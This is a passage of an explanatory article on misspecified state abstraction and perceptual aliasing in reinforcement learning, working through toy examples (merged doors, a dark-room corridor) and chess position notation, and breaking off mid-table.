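# Misspecified state abstraction in learned policies: when a compressed observation leaves out part of the state

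## States, histories and compressed states

State abstraction means describing a decision problem with fewer distinctions than the problem contains. A chess program that receives the board without the moves that led to it works from an abstraction. So do a video-game program that receives only the last few frames, a treatment rule that sorts patients into a few hundred groups, and a language-model agent that continues from a summary of its earlier work. Some abstraction is unavoidable because full records of what has happened are long and no two are alike. A system that treated each record as a separate case could never apply what it learned from one to another.

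An abstraction is misspecified when it leaves out something the decision depends on. Two situations that differ in value or call for different actions then reach the system as the same input. The system can do badly under the actual rules of the task while still scoring well on its designers' measure, particularly if they compute that measure from the same reduced description.

### Decision processes, policies and values

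The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Time runs in steps. At each step the world is in some state s and the agent, meaning whatever does the deciding, takes an action a. The agent then receives a number, the reward r, and the world moves to a new state s′. Two functions specify the process: the probability T(s′ | s, a) of each next state, and the expected reward R(s, a, s′). The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward,

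G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum.

A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The value of a state under a policy is the average return an agent gets if it starts there and follows the policy. The value of an action a in state s, usually written Q(s, a), is the average return after taking a in s and following the policy from then on. The true value of a policy is its expected return under the full rules of the task, regardless of how the policy is scored.

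"Markov" is a condition on what counts as a state. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as an equation between two forecasts,

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = p(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ),

with a matching equation for the reward. To someone who knows the present state and action, the past adds nothing. The position and velocity of a thrown ball meet this condition. The position alone does not, since a ball two metres up may be rising or falling.

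In practice an agent starts from its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. The full history trivially meets the Markov condition but is far too unwieldy to learn from. The goal is a Markov state, a summary of the history that predicts future rewards and states as well as the full history does. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by requiring that the predictions stay the same when any number of earlier steps are added.

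A state abstraction is a function φ that maps histories or detailed states to a smaller set of compressed states. The policy receives only the compressed state, so it must behave identically wherever φ gives the same output. The simplest case is a memoryless policy, which depends only on the current observation.

Aliasing occurs when φ maps two histories to the same compressed state although they differ in value or in best action. Two histories that lead to different futures can still be merged safely if they have the same value and the same best action. An abstraction can therefore fail the Markov condition without doing harm. Researchers have ranked abstractions by how much information they preserve and devised tests for harmful ones.

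### Missing from the sensors, or thrown away

Abel illustrates abstraction with a hiker walking back to a tent. The hiker could track every tree and every pace, but a map of six places, including the bridge and the camp, is enough to plan the route. The hiker can ignore clouds and passing birds.

Suppose, though, that the bridge floods after rain. A hiker who saw the rain but planned with the six-place map has discarded information, while one who slept through the rain never had it. Only the second hiker's problem is partial observability in the strict sense, where the sensors do not deliver the state. Its formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Reinforcement Learning*, the 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, lists incomplete perception, perceptual aliasing and hidden state as other names for the problem.

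People conflate state abstraction with partial observability because both lead to the same mathematics. Allen and colleagues start from a fully observable, deterministic process with four states and merge two of them. From the merged state, a certain action leads to a certain next state with probability 0.5, but the probability is 1 if one also knows the previous state and action. Merging the states introduced the randomness and turned a fully observable problem into a POMDP.

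The remedies differ, however. If φ discards information, that information is still available in the pipeline, and a designer can restore it by changing φ. If the sensors miss the information, the agent has to remember, infer or get a better sensor. Its policy should then be compared with the best policy that uses the whole history, since no policy could use more. In a common intermediate case, an engineer trains a robot in a simulator that provides the full state, then deploys it with a camera. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) presents one algorithm for training data that include the state and another for data that contain only observations. Both produce a memoryless policy, so access to the state during training improves the estimates used to learn the policy but does not add to the policy's inputs.

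Abel remarks that adding the last k steps to the state can typically restore the Markov property. This is a reasonable default, but no fixed k is enough in the four-state example. An agent that enters the merged state and repeats one action N times has to look back N + 1 steps to work out where it is. A single bit, updated at each step, would be enough to keep track of this.

### Two doors

An agent has three options at a fork. Road A gives no reward and leads to a door with nothing behind it. Road B gives a reward of −4 and leads to an identical-looking door with a reward of 10 behind it. Option C gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode immediately. Without discounting, the true values are 0 for A, −4 + 10 = 6 for B, and 3 for C, so the agent should take B.

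Now let φ map both doors to one compressed state, "door". This abstraction drops which road the agent took, even though the agent chose the road itself and nothing is hidden from it.

Most value learning relies on bootstrapping, which means updating the estimated value of one state from the estimated value of the next. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, each step moves an estimate a fraction α of the way towards a one-step target:

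Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

The estimate for road A therefore depends on the toll, which is zero, and the current estimate for "door", not on what lay behind the door on any particular trip. Let p be the share of door visits that came by road B. The door estimate settles at 10p, so the estimates at the fork are 10p for A, 10p − 4 for B and 3 for C. If the data come equally from both roads, the door estimate is 5 and the learner rates A at 5, B at 1 and C at 3, so it takes A and gets 0.

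More data will not help. Both roads are credited with the same value for the merged state, so B's estimated value is lower than A's by exactly the toll, whatever p is. *Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) gives a similar example in which no single value for the merged state works, because the right choice at one state requires that value to be negative and the right choice at another requires it to be positive.

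The task also does not determine the weight p. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) defines a reduced MDP with a free weight for each detailed state, so one abstraction yields many reduced MDPs. In a learning agent, the behaviour that gathers the data fixes the weights. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) proves that a regularised version of Q-learning converges when the agent's state is non-Markov, and that the solution depends on how often the behaviour policy visits each situation. Convergence therefore gives little assurance that the solution is right, since two learners that explore differently can converge to different solutions on the same task.

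Suppose next that the learner acts on its estimates and relearns them from its own visits. It takes A, finds nothing behind the door every time, and lowers its estimate for the door to 0. Its estimates at the fork are now 0 for A, −4 for B and 3 for C, so it switches to C. (If it updates in small increments, it switches sooner, as soon as the door estimate falls below 3.) It then stays with C, because C never leads to a door and the learner never gets new data about the door. It collects half of the available reward. This is hard to notice because the learner expects 3 from C and receives 3 in every episode.

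Exploration does not solve the problem either. Suppose the agent picks one of the three options at random with probability ε and otherwise takes its current favourite. While C is the favourite, the agent visits the door only through random choices, half of them by each road, so the door estimate climbs back towards 5 and A becomes the favourite. Most door visits are then by road A. The share by road B drops to ε/(3 − ε), about 3 per cent when ε is 0.1, and the door estimate falls towards roughly 0.3, which makes C the favourite again. A learner that re-estimates fully between policy changes alternates between A and C forever, while one that makes small running updates hovers near the switching point. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that simple environments like this can make Q-learning oscillate. It explains that the transition probabilities in a non-Markov environment depend on the policy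 in use, so each new policy changes the problem it was meant to solve.

One of two repairs that work is to ignore the door estimate and average complete returns from the fork, which is the Monte Carlo method. Trips by A earn 0, trips by B earn 6 and C earns 3, so the ranking is right even with the doors still merged. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) give a close precedent in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. In their example, two observations lead to the same merged state with no immediate reward, but only one of them reliably leads on to a payoff of 2. One-step learning gives both observations the same value, whereas averaging the payoffs of whole paths distinguishes them.

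The other repair is to have the agent remember one bit that records which road it took. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling studied a general version, in which the agent's actions include setting and clearing bits in an external memory that forms part of its input. With the bit, "door" splits into a state worth 0 and a state worth 10, and ordinary bootstrapping estimates every value correctly.

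| How the learner forms its estimates | Door | A | B | C | Choice | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors merged, equal data from both roads | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | A | 0 |
| Doors merged, relearned from its own trips by A | 0 | 0 | −4 | 3 | C | 3 |
| Doors merged, complete returns from the fork | not used | 0 | 6 | 3 | B | 6 |
| Doors kept apart by one bit | 0 or 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 | B | 6 |

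Many practical methods mix one-step targets with complete returns. On a two-step trip, they put weight 1 − λ on the one-step target and λ on the return the agent received. The estimate for B then exceeds the estimate for A by 10λ − 4, so the roads are ranked correctly when λ is above 0.4. If the door estimate has already fallen to 0, λ has to exceed 0.7 for B to rank above option C.

### A policy that exists and is not learned

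The best policy is to take B at the fork and then open the door. It needs no memory, depends only on the compressed states (fork and door), and would earn the full 6. The abstraction permits this policy, but bootstrapped learning on the abstraction does not find it.

Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, calls the two kinds of shortfall the policy-class gap and the learning gap. The policy-class gap is how far the best policy the agent can represent falls short of the ideal one. The learning gap is how far the policy it learns falls short of the best it can represent. Gözel computes both exactly in a control problem where the agent observes and steers one quantity while a second, which it never observes, keeps disturbing the first. This is a sensor gap, unlike the doors example. The best memoryless controller has a control cost 10.4 per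 cent higher than the ideal. The equations for a standard learner settle at a controller with a control cost 35 per cent higher than that of the best memoryless one.

The mechanism resembles the one in the merged-door example. The part of the learner that estimates values has to account for fluctuations caused by the hidden quantity using only the observed one. Its estimates therefore fall much too steeply as the observed quantity moves away from zero, with a fitted curvature of 16.7 instead of the correct 1.11. The controller, trained on those estimates, then corrects about fifteen times too hard. Gözel does not prove that a learner running on samples ends up at the predicted resting point, but six runs that started at the best memoryless controller all drifted away from that controller in the predicted direction.

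Looking further ahead before bootstrapping closes the gap abruptly. Up to λ = 0.95 nearly all of the excess cost remains, but by 0.99 it is down to a percent or so. Memory helped less than the two-door example suggests. Gözel trained neural networks with proximal policy optimization, a widely used deep reinforcement learning method, and gave some of them the last 32 observations, enough to estimate the hidden quantity. At λ = 0.9 the median cost was 0.3165 with the stacked observations and 0.3175 without. At 0.99 it was 0.2265 with stacking and 0.2338 without, against 0.2196 for the best memoryless controller. A table with separate entries for "door, by A" and "door, by B" uses its extra bit automatically, but a network that receives 32 numbers has to learn to use them. Stacking did help at λ = 0.9 in an earlier implementation of Gözel's, so this result probably reflects particular training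 set-ups more than memory in general.

Eberhard and colleagues modify Q-learning so that the agent keeps to one choice for as long as its observation stays the same. They prove that this method finds the best memoryless policy whenever rerouting the entrances to a merged state would leave the best policy unchanged. The doors example does not meet this condition, because swapping the far ends of the roads makes A a free route to 10 and therefore the best choice. Some condition of this sort is probably unavoidable, because finding the best memoryless policy is in general NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for NP-complete problems.

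### A policy that cannot be written

A small change to the doors produces a different failure. Put 10 behind both of them, and let one open only when pushed and the other only when pulled, with a wrong attempt ending the episode for nothing. Drop the toll and option C, and let a coin toss pick the road. A policy that receives only "door" must settle on some probability q of pushing, and it earns

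½ · 10q + ½ · 10(1 − q) = 5

for every q. An agent that remembers the road earns 10. Monte Carlo averaging is no help here, and neither is any other learning rule, because the better policy is not a function of the compressed state. Only a change of φ can reach it.

The coin toss is essential because an agent that chose its own road could always take the same one and always push, and merging the doors would then not reduce its reward. When two merged histories have different best actions, merging them hurts the best available policy only if that policy reaches both. In the original example, merging the doors caused harm because they had different values, which mattered at the fork one step earlier, and the best policy there visits only one of the doors.

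The loss also has no upper bound. Singh and colleagues give an example with two states that look the same to the agent. In the first, action A earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the second; in the second, action B earns R and moves it back. The wrong action loses R and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that can see the state earns R at every step. A memoryless policy that always takes the same action earns R at most once, then loses R at every step. Choosing between the actions with equal probability earns an average of zero. Alternating between A and B, which requires remembering only the last action, loses R at most once and earns R at every step thereafter. Since R can be arbitrarily large, Singh and colleagues conclude that the general hope of graceful degradation is unfounded. *Reinforcement Learning* takes a milder view, saying that Q-learning copes well with small violations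 of the Markov requirement. These claims can both be true, because the first concerns the worst case and the second concerns experience. However, a designer cannot determine which applies by counting the merged states.

The T-maze, a standard test of memory, has the same structure as the push-and-pull doors: a signal at the entrance determines which way to turn at the far end. Eberhard and colleagues note that keeping the first observation alongside the current one is enough to solve it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a more general theorem about pairs of histories that end in the same observation. It uses yes-or-no bets for which the chance of a yes is at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. A policy whose memory merges the two histories has to bet the same way on both, so its average regret, the shortfall against the best bets, is at least proportional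 to how often such pairs occur. An agent with low enough regret therefore cannot be merging them. The theorem covers histories that require opposite choices, so it does not apply to the merged doors at the end of roads A and B, where an agent can treat the two as one and have no regret.

### Wrong state and wrong objective

A policy can also fail because it was trained on the wrong score. A proxy value is a score that people use to train or judge a policy but that differs from the true value. Suppose the designer of the two-road problem counts only the payments made or received at the fork. The options then score 0, −4 and 3, so the learner chooses C however good its memory is.

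| | Trained on the true return | Trained on payments at the fork only |
|---|---|---|
| **Doors kept apart** | Takes B, earns 6 | Objective error: takes C, earns 3 |
| **Doors merged** | State error: takes A and earns 0, then may settle on C and earn 3 | Both errors: takes C, earns 3 |

Three of the four cells can end with the same choice and the same return, so watching the policy does not reveal which error produced it. Changing one thing at a time does reveal it. One more bit of memory fixes the problem if the only error is in the state, but changes nothing if the only error is in the objective. If both are wrong, neither repair is enough alone. In practice, a state error also tends to produce a proxy score. Evaluating road A with the merged model gives 5, which differs from the true value even though every reward in the data is correct.

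The *Philosopher's Stone Dice Game* (PSDG), a hobby project with an exact solver, contains an example of a state error. Two players draft dice. As PSDG's *How to play* explains, whoever takes a die keeps its top face and chooses which side faces the players. After the first scoring, a forward roll makes that side the new top. Two dice that both show a five may therefore have different chosen sides, such as a six and a four. The six will score a point in the second phase, but the four will score only if it matches the player's crystal die. A policy that receives only the top faces treats these two dice as identical, although both players saw which sides were chosen.

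PSDG's *Mortal vs Oracle* describes the project's "Mortal" demonstration, in which a simple learner picks among three options. The learner earns reward for top faces in training, but a later tiebreak scores bottom faces. This mismatch is a deliberate error in the objective. The code is not public.

PSDG also reports loss rates from its own runs of 5,000 games in which the opponent errs on the last draft pick. A solver-guided player loses 5.7 per cent of games if it recomputes its plan when the players later exchange dice. If it keeps its original plan, it loses 6.9 per cent when the exchange is simultaneous and 8.5 per cent when the opponent moves second. The solver has the full state throughout, so these differences show the effect of not updating the plan, not the effect of aliasing.

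## A corridor with identical dark rooms: what value learning settles on

Bootstrapped learning often converges even when two states look the same to the agent. In a small problem, its limit can be calculated by hand. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) does this for a modified Tiger problem, a standard exercise in acting under partial observability.

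An agent stands in a corridor at one of two labelled doors. The left door leads to a room with treasure and the right door to a room with a tiger. At each step the agent can swap to the other door or enter the room in front of it. Once inside, it stays forever. The treasure room gives a reward of 1 per step and the tiger room gives 0, whatever the agent does. Both rooms are dark, so they look identical from inside. An episode starts in either room or at either door, with equal probability.

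The compressed state is the latest observation, which is "left", "right" or "dark". The best policy enters at the left door and swaps at the right one. It needs no memory because the agent's actions in the dark make no difference.

### True values and learned values

Suppose the agent always enters and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The treasure room is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10, and the tiger room is worth 0. The agent is equally likely to be in either, so the true value of "dark" is 5. An agent at the left door spends one step without reward and then collects treasure forever, which is worth γ/(1 − γ) = 9. The right door is worth 0.

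Bootstrapping applies a Bellman operator, a rule that replaces each estimate with the expected reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Learning comes to rest at the operator's fixed point, the set of values that the rule leaves unchanged. With the two rooms merged, the fixed point satisfies

V(dark) = ½ + γV(dark),
V(left) = γV(dark),
V(right) = γV(dark).

The solution is 5 for "dark" and 4.5 for each door. The estimate for the merged state is correct, and both errors are at the doors, which the agent can tell apart. As with the two roads, bootstrapping assigns both doors a value based on the merged state's average, so each door's value mixes the tiger and the treasure even though the door leads to only one of them. Lambrechts and colleagues call the distance between the two sets of values the aliasing bias.

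The same equations apply when the agent also improves its policy. Let p be the share of its time in the dark that the agent spends with the treasure. The estimate for "dark" is 10p, so entering appears to be worth 9p at either door, while swapping first appears to be worth 8.1p because of the delay. Q-learning therefore enters at both doors for every p above zero. This wrong choice is stable, unlike in the example of the two roads, where the learner's choice depended on how it gathered its data. The agent loses 8.1 whenever an episode starts at the right door.

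Averaged over the four starting places, the learner's predicted and actual returns are both 4.75, because its errors at the two doors cancel. Comparing these averages would therefore not reveal the mistake, even though the best policy would earn 6.775.

### Longer returns and a critic that sees the room

One remedy is to count the actual rewards of the first m steps and bootstrap only after that. The table gives the resulting estimates for an agent that always enters after its first action and spends equal time in the two rooms.

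| Steps before bootstrapping | Left door, enter | Right door, enter | Right door, swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 4.95 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 5.36 | 3.65 | 4.46 |
| 10 | 7.26 | 1.74 | 6.36 |
| Full return | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |

With three-step returns, the values are still far off, but at the right door swapping already ranks above entering, so the policy is correct. Three steps are enough because the agent receives the treasure's reward as soon as it is in the room. If the first reward came after fifty steps in the dark, shorter returns would contain no reward that distinguishes the rooms.

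Another remedy gives the learner information that the policy will not have. In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values that guide the actor's training. In an asymmetric method, the critic receives the full state during training, usually in a simulator, while the actor receives only the compressed state. In the corridor, such a critic keeps separate values of 10 and 0 for the two rooms, so ordinary bootstrapping gives estimates of 9 and 0 for the doors. The designer discards the critic after training.

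Lambrechts and colleagues prove error bounds for critics that are linear in a fixed set of features. The bound for an ordinary critic has four terms, which account for limited data, limited features, a mismatch between the states where the critic learns and those it bootstraps from, and aliasing. The bound for a critic with the full state lacks the aliasing term. That term adds up, over future steps, how far the probabilities of the hidden states given the history are from their probabilities given only the compressed state.

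The bound is loose, however, so the theorem is more useful for locating the error than for predicting its size. For the corridor with one-step updates, the aliasing term is at least 20, although no return in the problem exceeds 10. The actual bias, also measured as a root-mean-square error weighted by visits, is about 1. This average understates the error at the doors, which is 4.5 at each, because the doors receive only 5 per cent of the weight.

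A critic with the full state can also make another error term larger. In the earlier example, two doors look identical, but one opens when pushed and the other when pulled. If the agent pushes half the time, the full-state critic estimates that pushing is 5 better than average at one door and 5 worse at the other. The actor observes only "door", so it can't fit either value and has to learn their average, zero. Zero is correct for a policy without memory, but it is harder to learn from noisy samples of +5 and −5. The critic also doesn't raise the average return of such a policy, which remains 5.

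### How researchers found the problem

Whitehead and Ballard (1991) introduced the term perceptual aliasing in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*. Their simulated agent moved blocks. The number of possible arrangements grows very fast with the number of blocks, so the agent received the features of only the few blocks it was attending to. It had to learn both to move blocks and to shift its attention from the same rewards. This is circular, because the agent needs a good description of the scene to learn the task but has to know the task to choose which blocks to describe.

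One-step Q-learning did only slightly better on this problem than choosing actions at random. Whitehead and Ballard then built a system that runs a cycle of perceptual actions before each physical action and uses a learning rule that suppresses the influence of merged states. It learned a simple block-manipulation task, starting with the easiest instances. The method depends on a deterministic world, where an action taken in a given state always has the same result.

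Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, gave the agent a predictive model to keep track of what it cannot currently see. One motivating case is a robot that sees only forwards and should back up only if a battery charger is behind it. The model is a hidden Markov model, a set of internal states with probabilities for the moves between them and for the observations each one produces. It distinguishes situations that lead to different observations.

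This criterion would not separate the two dark rooms, where the observation is always darkness and only the reward differs. Chrisman conjectured that an agent could not learn to make distinctions based on reward. McCallum refuted this in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (1993) with an algorithm that splits an internal state only when the split helps predict future reward. It creates as much memory as the task needs, rather than enough to model everything the agent perceives. The algorithm was slow, and it looked back only one step when it evaluated a split.

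A simpler approach is to give the agent its last k observations. *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* explains why no single k is satisfactory. The number of states grows exponentially with k, too short a window leaves states merged, and most tasks need different amounts of memory at different moments. In the corridor, the door drops out of the window after k steps in the dark. The estimates for entering at the two doors are then those in the table above with k in place of m. A window of ten observations still gives 7.26 and 1.74, whereas a single bit that records the door gives 9 and 0.

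*Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State* (McCallum, 1995) varies the window's length. Its algorithm, Utile Suffix Memory, stores recent experience in a tree and looks further back only along branches where doing so matters for the task. It uses statistical tests to separate real differences from noise.

Researchers still disagree about whether to train a memory to predict observations or to increase reward. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, side with McCallum in favoring reward. They train the memory's update rule together with the policy, adjusting both in the direction that raises total reward. On five tasks in which the past matters, their method outperformed two methods that train a memory of similar size to make predictions. The version for tasks with a fixed end uses all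 the reward up to the end of the episode, so merged states cannot bias it through bootstrapping. Kar and colleagues prove convergence to a point where small changes no longer help, but this may not be the best memory or the best policy.

### How much an abstraction can safely merge

In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006), Li, Walsh and Littman ranked state abstractions by what the merged states must have in common. The levels below run from strictest to loosest, and every abstraction that satisfies one level also satisfies those beneath it. A fifth level, omitted here, falls between the first two and requires merged states to have the same action values under every policy.

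| What merged states share | Definition | Result of Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Each action has the same expected reward and the same probability of leading to each compressed state | Finds the best policy |
| All optimal action values | Each action has the same value if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Finds the best policy |
| The optimal action and its value | One action is best in all of them and is worth the same in all of them | Finds the best policy, but estimates for inferior actions may never settle |
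| The optimal action only | One action is best in all of them, but its value may differ | Can settle on a wrong policy |

At the third level, the best action always ranks first. Suppose that this action, which the merged states share, has value v in each of them. However the data weight those states, its average is v and the average for an inferior action is lower. The estimate for the inferior action still shifts whenever the agent's behaviour changes the weights.

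Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to find a good policy at the fourth level, and the corridor is an example. Both actions are equally good in either dark room, so the rooms share an optimal action, but one room is worth 10 and the other 0. The two doors at the ends of roads A and B also belong to this level.

Real states rarely match exactly. Abel gives bounds on the loss from four kinds of approximate abstraction. If merged states have optimal action values that differ by at most ε, then the best policy for the abstract problem loses at most

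2ε/(1 − γ)²

in the original one. Merging shifts each action value by up to ε, and bootstrapping passes the shift on from later states, for a total error of at most ε/(1 − γ). An agent that compares two such estimates can choose an action that is worse by twice this amount. It can do so at every step, which contributes the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no return exceeds 10. With ε = 0.01, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 2. With ε = 0.05, the bound is 10, which guarantees nothing. At γ = 0.99, even ε = 0.01 gives a bound of 200, twice the largest possible return. The bound is useful for merging states that are very nearly equivalent, but of little use for the coarse abstractions that people use in practice.

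None of this reasoning requires the compressed states to be Markov. Majeed and Hutter (2018) illustrate this in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* with a grid where an agent walks to a target. Cells on either side of the diagonal mirror each other, so they can be merged in pairs. They then reverse the effects of "up" and "down" in one cell and adjust its rewards to compensate exactly. The cell and its mirror image now have different dynamics, but every action value is unchanged, so merging them is still safe.

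Majeed and Hutter prove a general version for environments in which the next observation and reward may depend on the entire history. If merged histories have optimal action values within ε of each other, the loss is at most 4ε/(1 − γ)². The theorem also covers merged actions, and it holds for any weighting of the merged histories. No such guarantee exists if merged histories are close only in their best achievable values. For example, the push and pull doors are each worth 10 to an agent that can tell them apart, but an agent that always pushes gets nothing at the pull door. The theorem is hard to apply because a designer must merge histories by their optimal action values, which the agent is still trying to learn. Majeed and Hutter leave open how to find such an abstraction.

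Learning a model of the compressed states raises a further difficulty, because standard proofs assume that repeated samples of a transition are independent and come from one distribution. When states are merged, each sample depends on which detailed state the agent was in, which depends on what it did earlier. In *Lost in abstraction*, Starre (2025) uses a method that tolerates dependent samples to prove that an agent can still learn an accurate model, and uses this result to extend existing performance guarantees. In Starre's experiments on several simulated planning problems, an abstract model improved decisions even though it discarded relevant information, because it pooled samples that the detailed model would have treated separately.

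### A test that compares short and long returns

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) proposes a way to detect aliasing without seeing the hidden state. The method estimates a policy's value twice, using a different λ (the weight on actual returns) each time. The difference between the estimates is the λ-discrepancy. The comparison is clearest between one-step estimates (λ = 0) and full returns (λ = 1). If the observations are Markov, these two estimates agree for every policy.

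For the two roads with merged doors and equal data, the one-step estimates are 5 for A and 1 for B, while the full returns are 0 and 6, a discrepancy of 5 on each road. If a fraction p of trips take B, the root-mean-square discrepancy over trips is 10√(p(1 − p)). It falls to about 1 when one trip in a hundred takes B, and to zero when none does. A learner that has settled on option C passes the test because it never reaches a door.

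The paper proves that if any policy has a non-zero discrepancy, a small random change to a policy with zero discrepancy will almost surely make it non-zero. In the example of the push and pull doors, an agent that chooses at random, as is common at the start of learning, pushes half the time. Both kinds of estimate are then 5 on either road, so the test misses the aliasing. If the agent pushes 60 per cent of the time, the full returns are 6 on one road and 4 on the other, while the one-step estimates remain at 5, so the test detects it.

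One experiment blends a fully observable T-maze with a partially observable one. The discrepancy is zero at the fully observable end and grows as the maze becomes less observable. But its size does not measure how much reward the agent loses. The agent that pushes 60 per cent of the time has a discrepancy of only 1, although it earns 5 less than an agent with memory. Merged states can also have very different values in a problem where the agent has no choice to make, and there merging them loses no reward. In practice the two estimates also differ by chance, so a tester needs enough data to distinguish a small discrepancy from noise.

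Some aliasing produces no discrepancy under any policy. Suppose every episode of the Tiger problem starts inside one of the dark rooms. The value estimate is then 5 for every λ, even though the agent could identify its room from a single reward. The aliasing is harmless here because no action matters in the rooms, but the example shows that zero discrepancy does not prove the observations are Markov.

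### Training the abstraction to keep states apart

A designer who has the detailed observations can train φ itself. Allen and colleagues use a neural network to encode each observation and score the encoding on two tasks. An inverse model uses the codes of two consecutive states to predict the action taken between them. A contrastive model uses the codes of two states to distinguish consecutive pairs from artificial ones. Neither task requires rewards or reconstructing the original image.

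The corridor shows why the inverse model is insufficient by itself. Suppose the encoder receives the true state, including the room, and can merge the rooms. When the agent moves from a door into the dark, the inverse model can identify the action as "enter" whichever room it is. Inside the room, the action has no effect, so no encoding could help identify it. Merging the rooms therefore doesn't make the inverse model less accurate. It does make the contrastive model less accurate, because the agent often goes from the left door to the treasure but never from the left door to the tiger, and merging gives the real pair and the false pair the same code.

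Allen and colleagues tested the method in a 6 × 6 grid world that the agent saw as images. They trained the encoder in advance, without rewards, and an agent that used this encoding learned as well as one that received the true coordinates. They also tested the method on a set of simulated control tasks with image inputs, this time training the encoder alongside the policy. The method learned from less experience than the leading methods of the time, and often matched or outperformed agents that received a compact, hand-designed state.

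The approach assumes that each observation identifies the underlying state, so it can correct a poor φ but cannot make up for a missing sensor. It can also miss distinctions that affect only rewards. For example, suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms that lead to the same exit, and the first room rewards pushing while the second rewards pulling. The rooms have the same predecessors and successors, so neither task trains the encoder to separate them. The merged process is still Markov, since no sequence of earlier codes predicts which room comes next, but an agent that uses it loses half the reward. The method can use rewards when they are available, and it would need to in a case like this.

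### Certifying that a representation is good enough

Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, starts from the decision instead of the dynamics. In this definition, a representation is adequate if the lowest expected loss achievable with it equals the lowest achievable with the full history. For a single decision, the excess loss is a sum over groups u of merged histories:

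Σᵤ [minₐ Σₕ p(h)ℓ(h, a) − Σₕ p(h) minₐ ℓ(h, a)],

where h runs over the histories in group u, p(h) is the probability of history h and ℓ(h, a) is the loss from taking action a after it. The first term makes one choice for the whole group, while the second makes the best choice for each history. The difference is zero exactly when all the histories in the group that can occur share a best action. For two actions, with a loss of 1 for a wrong choice, a group of total probability m contributes m × min(q, 1 − q), where q is the share of the group that requires the first action. The push and pull doors, with m = 1 and q = ½, give the maximum of ½, which corresponds to losing half the available reward.

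By this standard the observations in the corridor are adequate, because they permit the best policy. Q-learning still enters at both doors. This is possible because adequacy rules out a policy-class gap but not a learning gap. The λ-discrepancy can detect a learning gap but miss a policy-class gap, as it is large in the corridor but zero at the push and pull doors when the agent chooses at random.

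Huang then asks how much loss a tester must incur to find out whether a representation is adequate. The tester has a finite list of possible environments and knows whether the representation is adequate in each, but does not know which environment is the real one. Every action produces an observation and incurs a loss that the tester does not see. The tester must eventually answer yes or no, and be wrong with probability at most δ. For small δ, the lowest possible expected loss is approximately C log(1/δ). The constant C depends on the loss from each action and on how well the action's observations distinguish the real environment from those with a different answer.

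Suppose there are two possible environments and one useful check. The check has a cost of 0.5 and comes out positive with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in the other. C is then about 0.28. The cost of limiting the error to 1 per cent is about 1.3, and each further tenfold reduction adds about 0.65. If no action distinguishes two environments with different answers, testing cannot settle the question. Uncertainty can raise the cost even when the answer is the same. Huang constructs a case in which two environments produce identical observations but call for different checks, and a tester who cannot tell them apart incurs twice the minimum cost.

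These results apply to a fixed representation and a complete list of environments with known probabilities. The theory does not cover switching to another representation or repairing the current one. A designer whose neural network has learned its own encoding from images has no such list, and would have to supply one for the guarantee to apply.

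## Chess from a single position: networks that cannot see repetition

The rules of chess determine what an adequate representation must contain. Both players see every piece, but the board is not the whole state, because two of the rules for ending a game depend on earlier moves. Either player can claim a draw once a position has occurred three times, or after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

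### What a FEN string records

Programs usually exchange positions in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), a line of text with six fields. The first four give the pieces on the board, the side to move, the castling rights and any square where a pawn can capture en passant. The last two are the halfmove clock, which counts single moves by either side since the last capture or pawn move, and the fullmove number, which gives the current move of the game. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) contrasts this record of a single position with PGN, a format that stores all the moves of a game.

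FEN's halfmove clock records enough history to apply the fifty-move rule, but no FEN field does the same for repetition. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for tracking positions through a game, uses similar fields and notes that they omit the earlier positions needed to judge repetition draws.

*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) credits Ewerhart (2002) with defining the "z-position", a state that combines the current position with whatever information the repetition and fifty-move rules require. Two games with the same z-position therefore have the same possible continuations and results. The z-position can leave out positions from before the last capture or pawn move, because those moves cannot be undone and the earlier positions cannot recur.

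### One string, two results

Suppose Black's king has just captured a piece on e7, leaving it alone against White's king on e3 and rook on a3. The capture reset the fifty-move clock to 0, and White is about to make move 61. Here are two ways the game might continue.

| Move | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | Rb3 Kd7 | Ra2 Kd7 |
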